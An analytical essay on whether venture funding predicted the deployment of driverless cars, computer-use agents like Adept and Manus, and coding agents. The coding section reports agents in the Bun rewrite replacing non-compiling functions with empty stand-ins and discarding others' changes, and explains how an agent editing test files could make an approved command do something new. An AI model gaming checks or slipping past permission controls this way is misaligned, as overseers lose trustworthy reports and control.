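Two California agencies regulate self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may use public roads and whether a person must sit at the wheel. The Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates ride-hailing companies and limousines, decides whether a company may carry passengers in the car and charge them.

A company starts with a DMV permit to test its cars with a trained driver, who can take over at any moment. The driver doesn't approve the car's actions in advance but can prevent most harm, much as a programmer can interrupt a coding agent. A second permit allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and requires the company to carry $5 million of insurance, keep a communication link to each car and tell the police how to deal with one. A third permit covers deployment, meaning use by the public.

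The commission has its own sequence of permits. Pilot permits let a company give free rides, and deployment permits let it charge fares. The commission issues both kinds for service with or without a driver.

| Company | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Fares for driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2014 (as Google) | October 2018 | August 2023 |
| Cruise | 2015 | October 2020 | June 2022, suspended October 2023 |
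| Zoox | 2016 | September 2020 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Pony.ai | 2017 | May 2021, suspended that November | None |
| Argo AI | By 2021 | None | None |

Waymo took nine years to get from the first permit to the last, and Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, took seven. Dozens of other companies never got past testing with a driver. More money could pay for more test miles, but companies still needed the agencies' approval.

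The agencies also widened each company's authority in stages, so a count of permits alone does not show how much authority each permit granted. Cruise's first permit to charge fares covered 30 cars in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion into a territory of 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego.

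Arizona required much less than California. Under an order the governor issued in 2018, a company had authority to operate driverless cars once it stated in writing that they met certain conditions. Waymo had the same cars and funding in both states, but because of this difference in rules, it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

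### What became of the heavily funded companies

Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI within months of the company's founding in Pittsburgh in 2016. Volkswagen later put in $2.6 billion, partly by contributing its own self-driving unit, in a deal that valued Argo at over $7 billion. In May 2022 Argo began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin, but they carried only its own employees. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding the company that October, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off.

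Cruise got further, and in June 2022 it became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, well ahead of Waymo. In March of that year, Waymo was still limiting its driverless rides in the city to employees, late at night (Geurkink 2022, *Mobility Tech Report*). GM had bought Cruise in 2016 and then brought in outside investors, including the Japanese group SoftBank in 2018. GM, Honda, Microsoft and Walmart invested a further $2.8 billion in early 2021.

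On October 2, 2023, another driver's car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

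In March 2022, GM paid SoftBank $2.1 billion for its stake in Cruise, 19 months before Cruise lost its permits. An investor could therefore get its money out of Cruise even if the service didn't last, which is one reason to be careful about treating investors' decisions as forecasts of deployment.

Other well-funded companies survived with smaller ambitions. According to F-Prime, Nuro gave up running its own vehicles to license its technology, and Motional cut about 40% of its staff. The trucking company TuSimple became the first self-driving company to go public when it listed in April 2021 at a value of $8.5 billion. It wound down its American business and left the Nasdaq in early 2024.

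### Why venture data missed Waymo's early years

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and paid for it out of its own profits. It had spent $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, according to a filing in a later lawsuit. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, but took no outside money until March 2020, so it had no recorded venture funding for its first eleven years.

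A ranking of self-driving companies by venture money at the start of 2020 would therefore have put Cruise near the top, with about $7 billion in commitments, and left Waymo out. Waymo raised its first outside round later that year and opened its driverless service in Phoenix seven months afterward. Hussain (2020), in *Mobility Tech*, recorded $3 billion of venture money for Waymo by then, but hardly any of it could have paid for the technology in those cars.

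Waymo appears in the data from 2020 onward, but its figures combine outside investment with money from its parent company, Alphabet. For example, Alphabet led the $5.6 billion round in 2024. A parent company funding its own subsidiary makes a different judgement from an outside fund choosing among many startups.

Baidu, also a profitable company, developed Apollo Go internally. So the largest driverless services in both the United States and China began with money that venture databases do not record. The same gap makes it hard to compare agent startups with Google's and Microsoft's agents.

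### Forecasts made at the peak

In October 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Three years later GM closed Cruise's service. In July 2021 Argo, Ford and the ride-hailing company Lyft announced plans for at least 1,000 self-driving cars on Lyft's network within five years. Argo shut down 15 months later. Aurora, a trucking company that listed in 2021, came closer to its forecast. It planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023 and did so in spring 2025.

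Analysts also overestimated future funding. In August 2021, Hussain predicted that mobility startups would raise another $250 billion by 2025. PitchBook's later figures show that they raised about $142 billion from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. To reach the forecast even by the end of 2025, they would have had to raise about $108 billion that year, more than they raised in the record year of 2021.

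*State of investment of autonomous vehicles*, published by the law firm Haynes Boone around the start of 2021, warned that development was expensive and taking longer than expected. It also reported that analysts expected investment to be even higher in 2021, which proved correct. Hussain's 2020 report better predicted which companies would succeed. It argued that technology companies with large cash reserves were pulling ahead of carmakers, based on which companies could afford to wait rather than which had raised the most.

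### Was the funding right about anything?

The case can support two conclusions. One is that investors were right about the technology but wrong about the date and the companies. The other is that the money reflected little more than general optimism, and that driverless taxis would have arrived at about the same time without it.

Self-driving companies' share of AI investment rose at least sixfold between 2015 and mid-2018, more than two years before the public could ride in a driverless taxi. If investors had simply had more money for AI, every kind of AI startup could have grown in proportion. The rising share suggests that investors had picked out self-driving cars in particular, a technology that did eventually work.

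The 2021 peak is much less informative. Total venture funding reached a record of more than $800 billion that year, according to the OECD, and self-driving companies raised only 18% more than in 2020. Hussain attributed the boom in mobility startups partly to the ease of listing on the stock market, writing that "successfully exiting no longer necessitates successfully commercializing". Investors who can sell their shares before a product works have less reason to ask when it will work. This fits the research on investment booms, which finds that investors back riskier companies when money is plentiful.

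After 2021, funding and deployment often moved in opposite directions. In 2023, funding reached its lowest level in four years, and California let Waymo charge for driverless rides. In 2025, funding fell by more than 80%, while Waymo's weekly rides more than doubled between October 2024 and February 2026. In both cases, a forecast of slower deployment based on the fall in funding would have been wrong.

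The record funding of 2026 mostly followed deployment. Waymo was already providing 400,000 rides a week when it raised $16 billion. A lawyer who works on private equity deals told Vidal and Gupta that private equity investors want growth and a way to sell within five to ten years, and lack patience for companies that may be 10 to 20 years from earning revenue. The 2026 funding may well pay for more cars and service in more cities, but it adds little evidence that driverless taxis can work, because they had been carrying riders in Phoenix since 2020.

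On balance, the early shift in investors' choices was a real but imprecise signal, and the size of the later boom added almost nothing to it. Even the early shift did not show when driverless taxis would arrive, because an investor who expected them within two years and one who expected them within ten could both have bought shares in the same round.

The three dates are:

- **First large funding round:** 2016, when Zoox raised about $200 million.
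- **Funding peak so far:** 2026, led by Waymo's $16 billion round. The earlier boom peaked in 2021.
- **First routine consequential action without prior human approval:** October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

Funding rose about four years before the first public driverless service and about eight years before Waymo reached 100,000 rides a week in August 2024. The case counts as a hit because Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai all ran driverless services after funding rose, although Cruise kept its authority in California for only 16 months. Judged separately, Argo would be a false alarm and Waymo would be close to a miss, because Waymo first took outside investment only seven months before its cars began carrying the public without drivers.

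## Adept: an agent startup funded before its product worked

Adept, a San Francisco startup, raised $415 million in 2022 and 2023 to build an AI model that could operate any software a person can. In June 2024, before the startup had a widely used product, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and most of its staff. AI agents can now do much of what Adept promised, but the most capable ones run mainly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

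### What Adept promised and raised

David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, founded Adept in 2022 with several others, including the Google researchers Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar. Vaswani was the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He told Fortune (2022) that Adept wanted machines to "perform actions for people, not just have conversations with them".

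Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), published on September 14, demonstrated a model connected to the Chrome browser. A user typed a request, and the model carried it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. In one video, one sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Adept had sped up the videos, and it acknowledged that the model could not do everything and sometimes needed a person to correct it. Adept gave no success rates in the announcement. It predicted that "a few years from now" people would mostly control computers by describing what they wanted.

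Adept had already raised $65 million in a Series A round when, on March 14, 2023, Adept (2023) announced a $350 million Series B led by General Catalyst and Spark Capital. Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture arms of two business software companies, Workday and Atlassian, also invested. The two rounds total $415 million, which is consistent with the "over $410 million" in Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). The company was worth about $1 billion on paper.

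A Series B usually pays for expansion, but Adept planned to spend its Series B on developing products, training models and hiring. Spark Capital's partner was still looking forward to the "initial products". A forecaster who relied on the name of the round would have expected deployment much too soon.

Fifteen months later, on June 28, 2024, Amazon hired Luan and four other co-founders. Vaswani and Parmar had already left to start another company. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology, according to GeekWire, which published Amazon's internal memo about the deal. The memo lists Adept's agent technology, models and a few datasets. Adept had around 100 employees on LinkedIn, and Amazon said about 20 would stay at Adept. The companies did not disclose the price.

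Adept said that building both its own general models and a product for businesses would have meant devoting "significant attention" to raising more money. The $415 million it had raised was evidently not enough to do both. Best of AI's *Amazon hires founders away from AI startup Adept* (2024), a summary of TechCrunch's report, describes Adept as having struggled to bring a product to market.

### How small errors defeat long tasks

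An agent that operates a screen repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action such as clicking a button, and then has to check whether the action worked. A shop's agent with a dedicated refund tool can refund a customer in one call. Without one, it might need fifteen clicks on the payment website a clerk would use, and one wrong click could open another customer's order.

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ:

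| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 1 in 12 million |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.4% | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 73% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would usually succeed at a task as short as the Salesforce example, so its makers could easily film a convincing demonstration. The same agent would fail almost four in five 30-step tasks.

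The last two columns use the average number of steps in two versions of OSWorld, a test in which agents do office work on a real computer. The row for 99.4% comes close to the actual results. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), leading models completed 79% to 83% of tasks in the original test, and Claude Opus 4.7, working one action at a time, completed 13.9% in the new one. The match is partly luck, because the newer tasks are also harder in other ways. Some change while the agent is working, for example. The researchers found that agents rarely failed at basic clicking and more often forgot an instruction, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work.

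Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixed half of its mistakes, it would complete 20% of the 318-step tasks instead of 4%. If it fixed nine in ten, it would complete 73%. But the agents in the study spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as when one agent uploaded a project's code as instructed and exposed a secret access key along with it.

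### When the capability arrived

When investors backed Adept, they had little independent evidence about how well such agents worked. Researchers released *OSWorld*, with 369 tasks, in April 2024 and described it as the first test environment of its kind. Many earlier benchmarks were recorded demonstrations and gave the agent no working computer to operate.

Anthropic released a preview of a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, four months after Amazon's deal with Adept. OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. In March 2025, Amazon released Nova Act, a tool for building browser agents, from a laboratory that Luan led. Scores on OSWorld then rose quickly:

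| Date of release or test | Model | Maker | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 14.9% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 28.0% |
| July 2025 | computer-use-preview | OpenAI | 31.3% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% |

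The first two scores come from GReverse, a technology site. DevStyleR reported the GPT-5.4 score, which is OpenAI's own. The other three come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The scores from July 2025 onward are for a revised version of the test, which accounts for some of the rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 35.8% on that version.

People complete about 72% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed that level three years after Adept's Series B. By then, a company no longer had to train its own model to compete. In May 2026, Pointer reached 83.6% with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7.

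The original tasks take a person about two minutes, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can do longer work. In OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts to bank records, respond to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks at about $72 an attempt, or roughly $350 for each task completed. None of the models that the researchers compared by task length completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person over 163 minutes.

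By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had completed 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, according to Steel.dev, which warns that Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. The headline scores are much higher because they include credit for partly finished work. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An expense claim with every receipt attached but the wrong total could earn most of the credit, but an employer could not let an agent submit it unchecked. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so these figures may already be out of date.

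InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms and update customer records. Adept demonstrated the same kind of work four years earlier.

### Manus and its sale to Meta

Butterfly Effect, a Chinese startup founded in the same year as Adept, launched its agent, Manus, in March 2025, when better models were available. Manus carries out tasks such as browsing the web, writing reports and booking travel. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the company raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, and later moved to Singapore. Within eight months of the launch, its revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year.

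Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began a review in January, and on April 27, 2026 the country's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus resumed independent operations on September 1 under its original founders.

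On October 8, Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and several earlier investors. The reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). Manus faces pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build agents into their main products, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026, *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了*, "Over 3.3 billion yuan: Manus lands the largest single round for a Chinese agent startup, with Tencent investing").

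Adept raised its largest round before it had a product on the market. Manus already had paying customers when it raised its own largest round, so that investment mostly confirms demand that was visible in its revenue. The round may also pay for less expansion than its size suggests, since Manus has given few details of its plans and some of the money may have gone toward the buyback.

Manus's revenue does not measure how much authority customers give it, and much of its work is generating content, such as reports. Its new app Cue, released on September 29, comes closer to real authority. Cue gives an agent its own phone number and a digital wallet with a budget that the user sets, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). If the agent can spend within that budget without asking, the user has given it standing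 permission to pay. No published figures show how often Cue's agents make payments.

### A false alarm or the right category?

For Adept itself, funding was a false alarm. Investors put in $415 million, but there is no public record of a customer routinely letting Adept's software take consequential actions without approval. A forecaster could try to avoid this error by counting only money raised by companies with a product in regular use. That rule would have excluded Adept and kept Manus's 2026 round. But it would also remove most of the early warning that makes funding attractive as a forecast, because deployment has already begun by the time a round qualifies.

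Adept's investors can argue that they were right about AI agents even though they picked the wrong company. Greylock, which backed Adept, argued that AI models were excellent at understanding and generating but could not yet act, and that the next leap would be to combine these abilities with action. The benchmark scores support that prediction. By the end of 2025, customers could also use some browser agents that carried out whole tasks without asking for approval.

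Almost any failed investment can be defended this way if the category is wide enough. Adept's goal, a model that can use any software, is narrow enough to test, and models have made great progress toward it. But neither Adept nor Greylock predicted a year, so a forecaster would have needed other evidence, such as benchmark scores, to estimate when useful agents would arrive.

There is also little sign that Adept's funding brought the technology forward. Anthropic and OpenAI developed their models separately. Adept's people and technology may have helped Amazon build Nova Act, but Amazon's models are not among the leaders on either version of OSWorld.

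Adept's round also makes the 2023 funding total a poor guide to when agents were deployed. CB Insights' figures imply that agent startups raised about $1.3 billion that year. If that count included Adept, about a quarter of the money went to a company that never deployed its product widely. PitchBook's later agent count omits OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did most to make such agents work.

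The three dates for Adept are:

- **First large funding round:** March 2023, when it raised $350 million.
- **Funding peak so far:** March 2023, the same round.
- **First routine consequential action without prior human approval:** none on public record.

Adept counts as a false alarm because its system did not gain real authority. The investors' bet on agents as a category was much better, but other companies supplied the capability, and the funding did not indicate when it would arrive.

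## Coding agents: funding and authority rose together

Unlike Adept's backers, early investors in coding agents did not wait long for a working product. Cognition, which makes Devin, raised $175 million in April 2024 with almost no revenue. By late 2025 many programmers were letting agents edit files and run commands without approving each step. Coding startups raised most of their money after their revenue had started to grow, so the funding gave little early warning that agents would gain this authority.

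### Funding rounds and product steps

Coding tools have gained authority gradually. GitHub's Copilot, launched in 2021, suggested the next few lines, which the programmer could accept or ignore. Later tools could edit whole files, then run commands, and eventually work in the background while the programmer did something else. Most mistakes affect only the programmer until the change is merged into the shared version of the code or released to users.

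| Date | Funding | Product step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anysphere raises $8 million | Anysphere launches Cursor, an editor that suggests and rewrites code |
| Early 2024 | Cognition raises $21 million, then $175 million at a $2 billion valuation | Cognition introduces Devin, which takes on whole tasks |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Anysphere raises $105 million | Cursor gains an agent that edits several files and runs commands |
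| Early 2025 | Cognition raises hundreds of millions at nearly $4 billion | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands |
| May and June 2025 | Anysphere raises over $900 million at $9.9 billion | GitHub and OpenAI release agents that work unattended in the cloud and propose finished changes |
| September 2025 | Cognition raises over $400 million at $10.2 billion | GitHub previews a command-line version of Copilot's agent |
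| October and November 2025 | Anysphere raises $2.3 billion at $29.3 billion | Cursor 2.0 relies more on autonomous agents |
| February and March 2026 | No round by either startup | GitHub opens its command-line agent to all Copilot subscribers, and Claude Code gains an "auto mode" |
| May 2026 | Cognition raises over $1 billion at $26 billion | Agents rewrite the program Bun in 11 days |
| August and September 2026 | SpaceX buys Anysphere for $60 billion; Cognition raises over $2 billion at $48 billion | GitHub describes using agents to rewrite the software behind Copilot |
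| October and November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the stock market | GitHub makes isolated local environments generally available for Copilot |

Other coding startups raised large sums in 2024. Magic raised $117 million in February, Codeium $150 million in August and Poolside $500 million in October. Codeium later renamed itself Windsurf, and Cognition bought it in 2025.

### How permission works in a coding agent

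A programmer might ask an agent to fix a shop's web page that shows customers the wrong refund. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, merges the change and puts the new page online. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work roughly this way. *GitHub Copilot CLI is now in public preview* (Willison, 2025) describes such tools as accepting typed instructions and being able to modify files and run commands.

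At the strictest setting, the agent needs the programmer's approval for every edit and command, but programmers who get hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

The programmer can instead list commands that the agent may run without asking. The list might include the command that runs the tests but not the one that puts a page online. Such lists control which commands the agent runs better than they control what those commands do. The test command runs whatever the test files contain, so an agent that can edit those files can make an approved command do something new.

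A third method is to have a program check each tool call before it runs and allow it, block it or ask the user. The program may apply a fixed rule, such as blocking any command that deletes a folder, or it may be another AI model that judges whether the action fits the user's request.

Isolated environments, or sandboxes, limit the harm an agent can do by giving it a copy of the code to work on and restricting its access to the rest of the computer and the internet. Channel Insider's *Cognition Hits $48B Valuation as Demand for Devin Surges* (2026) reports that Devin works in sandboxed environments. An agent can run in a sandbox for hours without approval and still have no real authority, as long as a person decides whether its work leaves the sandbox.

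The Bun rewrite shows why written instructions are a weak substitute for such limits. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that agents sharing one copy of the code began interfering with each other within two minutes. One ran a command that discards unsaved changes. Sumner had the agents' instructions changed to forbid such commands, and the work resumed. Later, tests that used up the machine's memory and disk space "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", so Sumner had the operating system limit how much each test could use, though the machine still crashed several times.

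### Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code. Until then, users who didn't want to approve each action could approve whole categories in advance or turn off approval requests. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks each action before it runs, allowing routine ones and blocking risky ones, such as deleting many files or sending private data elsewhere. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and after repeated blocks Claude Code asks the user.

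Auto mode shifts the approval of individual actions from a person to a model. By changing one setting, a user could let an agent do more on its own, even though the agent ran on the same AI model as before. This greatly increased the agent's authority for users who had approved every step, but it added a safeguard for those who had already turned off all approval requests. The net effect depends on how many users of each kind adopted auto mode.

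This change did not require a funding round first, and it could not have shown up in venture data. An analyst tracking coding agents' authority month by month would learn more from release notes and default settings than from funding announcements.

### How people use coding agents

The largest study of coding agents in use is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, though in about 2% of sessions the average was over 100.

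People who knew the subject well delegated more. An expert's instruction led to about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's. The difference appeared in every kind of work, so it is not only because experts choose longer tasks.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent on operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. This is the study's best evidence of a shift from generating code to operating software, but it does not show how many of those sessions involved systems that other people relied on, or whether a person approved the critical step.

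The study also leaves out the sessions most likely to involve real authority. It covers only interactive use, in which a person and the agent take turns. Anthropic excluded cases where another program starts Claude Code, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

Public code gives a broader view because many agents leave a signature on their changes. Anthropic cites a study of 128,000 public GitHub projects that found signs of coding agents in 16% to 23% of them at the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created after that date. Anthropic presents this in its introduction as a doubling in the share of all GitHub projects, but new projects have no established practices to change and may differ greatly from older ones. Both studies probably undercount agent use, since users can remove the signatures.

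Other companies' figures also point to heavy use. GitHub reports in *Copilot* that its agent contributes each month to 1.2 million pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone can review before merging. Orosz's *How Codex is built* (2026) reports that more than a million developers were using Codex each week by February 2026, five times the usage at the start of January. Both figures come from the companies, and neither measures how many changes went live without a person's approval.

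### The Bun and Copilot rewrites

Two rewrites in 2026 show how much work people now give to coding agents. Each moved a large program into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

| | Bun | Copilot's agent runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of the original code | Over 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
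| Human role | One engineer directed the agents, checked samples and merged the result | One engineer did most of the directing, with a team behind them, and people reviewed the changes |

For Bun, Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it would fail, and another applied the corrections. Sumner spent most of the time watching the process and changing the agents' instructions when they made mistakes. At one point, when some functions would not compile, the agents replaced them with empty stand-ins. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year, and says the team would never have attempted it by hand.

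The agents at GitHub worked in smaller steps, delivering the new Rust code in 128 pull requests while the company kept releasing Copilot, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in AI costs (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), but left out the reviewers. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

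Both projects also advertised the products of the companies behind them. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. Independent programmers were less impressed with the Bun rewrite. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found on July 27 that Bun had published no stable release since May 12, and that its bot's open pull requests had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* documents that Sumner had announced and missed several release dates by mid-August.

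People were nevertheless using the new code, which Anthropic had shipped inside Claude Code on June 17. Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. The agents had written software that many people relied on, but an engineer had decided to merge it. The rewrites are therefore strong evidence that agents can do large projects and much weaker evidence that companies let them release code on their own.

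Bun may since have moved closer to that point. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits, or recorded changes, from the bot in one month and 790 from Sumner. Piirainen also quotes Sumner saying that most of the project's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Nobody could carefully read 15,800 changes in a month, though many may still have been waiting for approval.

### Did investors lead or follow?

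Cognition's first large round came well before deployment. Fortune (2024) reported that when the company sought a $2 billion valuation in March 2024, it was about four months old and had "generated no real revenue". Clark's *Six-Month-Old AI Coding Startup Valued at $2 Billion by Founders Fund* reports that investors had valued it at $350 million a month before the deal. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, solved 13.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub issues. Contrary Research compares this with 4.8% for Claude 2 and 1.7% for GPT-4.

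The chief executive later conceded that the Devin of 2024 was, for the most part, "still a very junior engineer" (Wu, 2025, *Funding, growth, and the next frontier of AI coding agents*). Devin's annualised revenue, meaning current sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025. Investors who bought shares in April 2024 therefore did so about a year before sales became substantial.

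Anysphere, by contrast, raised most of its money after customers had shown that they wanted its product. It had raised $3.38 billion in total by the time SpaceX agreed to buy it, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*. About $3.2 billion of that, or 95%, came from the rounds of June and November 2025. The company had therefore raised less than $200 million before its annualised revenue reached $500 million.

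The prices investors paid also tracked revenue. The table combines valuations with revenue figures from The Next Web (2026) for Cursor and from SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026) for Cognition.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anysphere | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
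| November 2025 | Anysphere | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026 (talks) | Anysphere | About $50 billion | $2 billion in February | 25 |
| May 2026 | Cognition | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September 2026 | Cognition | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 |

Cognition's valuation rose by 85% between May and September 2026, and its revenue rose by about the same proportion. Someone who already knew the revenue would have learned almost nothing from the new valuation. Investors valued the company at about 53 times its annual revenue in both months, which implies that they expected a great deal of growth, but no more in September than in May.

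Revenue is an imperfect measure of deployment. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* reports that Cognition's revenue grew from $37 million to $492 million in a year, but part of that growth came from acquiring Windsurf, which, according to Wu, more than doubled the company's annualised revenue. Revenue also doesn't measure authority, because a customer pays whether the agent merges its own code or waits for a reviewer.

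Better AI models could have driven both the revenue and the funding. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and, in October, an improved version that solved 49% of a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Sales of Devin and Cursor rose sharply over the following months. This timing fits the view that Cognition's investors anticipated better models and that later investors reacted to what those models made possible.

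The dates of later rounds don't show whether investors were reacting to new models or to sales. Anthropic and OpenAI released major models in February, May, August and September 2025, so almost any round would have closed soon after a release. Anysphere's June round came two weeks after one, Cognition's September round a month after another, and Anysphere's November round six weeks after a third.

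Copilot offers a better test because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, funds it without venture money. It went through the same steps as the startups' products at about the same time. GitHub released an unattended agent in May 2025. It added one that works in the command line that September (GitHub, 2025). Willison notes that the command-line version ran by default on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that the startups could also buy. A coding agent therefore did not need venture money to gain these powers, and access to good models seems to have mattered more. Competition from the startups may still have sped up GitHub's releases.

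Investors also respond to possible acquisitions. In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Techzine reports that investors became more interested in coding companies after the announcement. Part of Cognition's 2026 funding may therefore reflect hopes of a similar sale, and that part would be weak evidence of what its agents are allowed to do.

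### Funding that agent totals leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude Code and Codex, raised far more than the coding startups, but most of their money appears in venture data as funding for AI models. In the first nine months of 2026, the two companies together raised $227 billion, while Cognition raised a little over $3 billion.

PitchBook's agent total for 2025 leaves out both companies. If it includes Anysphere and Cognition, their rounds make up at least 15% of the $24.2 billion. An analyst using that total to explain the spread of coding agents would then account for Cursor and Devin but miss Claude Code, Codex and Copilot.

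Anysphere's Cursor and Cognition's Devin have also relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so money those companies raise to train a model can improve a startup's agent without appearing in the startup's funding. Both startups have begun training their own models, which should reduce this dependence.

Venture data will now cover even less of the coding-agent market, because SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Anthropic is now a listed company. Cognition remains in the data, but not always as an agent company. AlleyWatch's *The September 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) labels it "AI software engineering", so a search for "agent" in the company descriptions would miss its round, the third-largest in the US that month.

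### Why software came first

Programmers can often test an agent's work automatically. Bun's tests make over a million checks, and because the team had written the tests in a different language from the program itself, they worked unchanged on the new version. The agents could try a fix, run the tests and try again without waiting for a person. This method suits a rewrite unusually well because the old program already shows what the new one should do, while a new feature has no earlier version to match.

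Tests still miss faults. Bun's new version passed every test on every platform before Sumner merged it, but 19 new faults have since been found in it. In one, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but in the new language it did not run in the released program. The team has fixed all 19.

Mistakes in code are also comparatively easy to undo, because programmers keep every earlier version and can return to one within minutes. But restoring the code does not undo damage outside it, for example if the agent working on the shop's website deletes customer records or publishes a password.

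The person who gives a coding agent permission to act often owns the system it acts on. Programmers can let an agent run commands on their own laptops without asking a regulator or a customer, and they bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Waymo needed permits from two agencies before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, while a Claude Code user only has to change a setting. This helps explain why permission followed capability so much faster in software than in driverless cars.

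These advantages shrink as the agent's work comes closer to affecting other people. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), OpenAI's own account, describes humans as "fully accountable for every line that ships". Companies can hold people accountable without having them approve every change, but many still require a review before merging.

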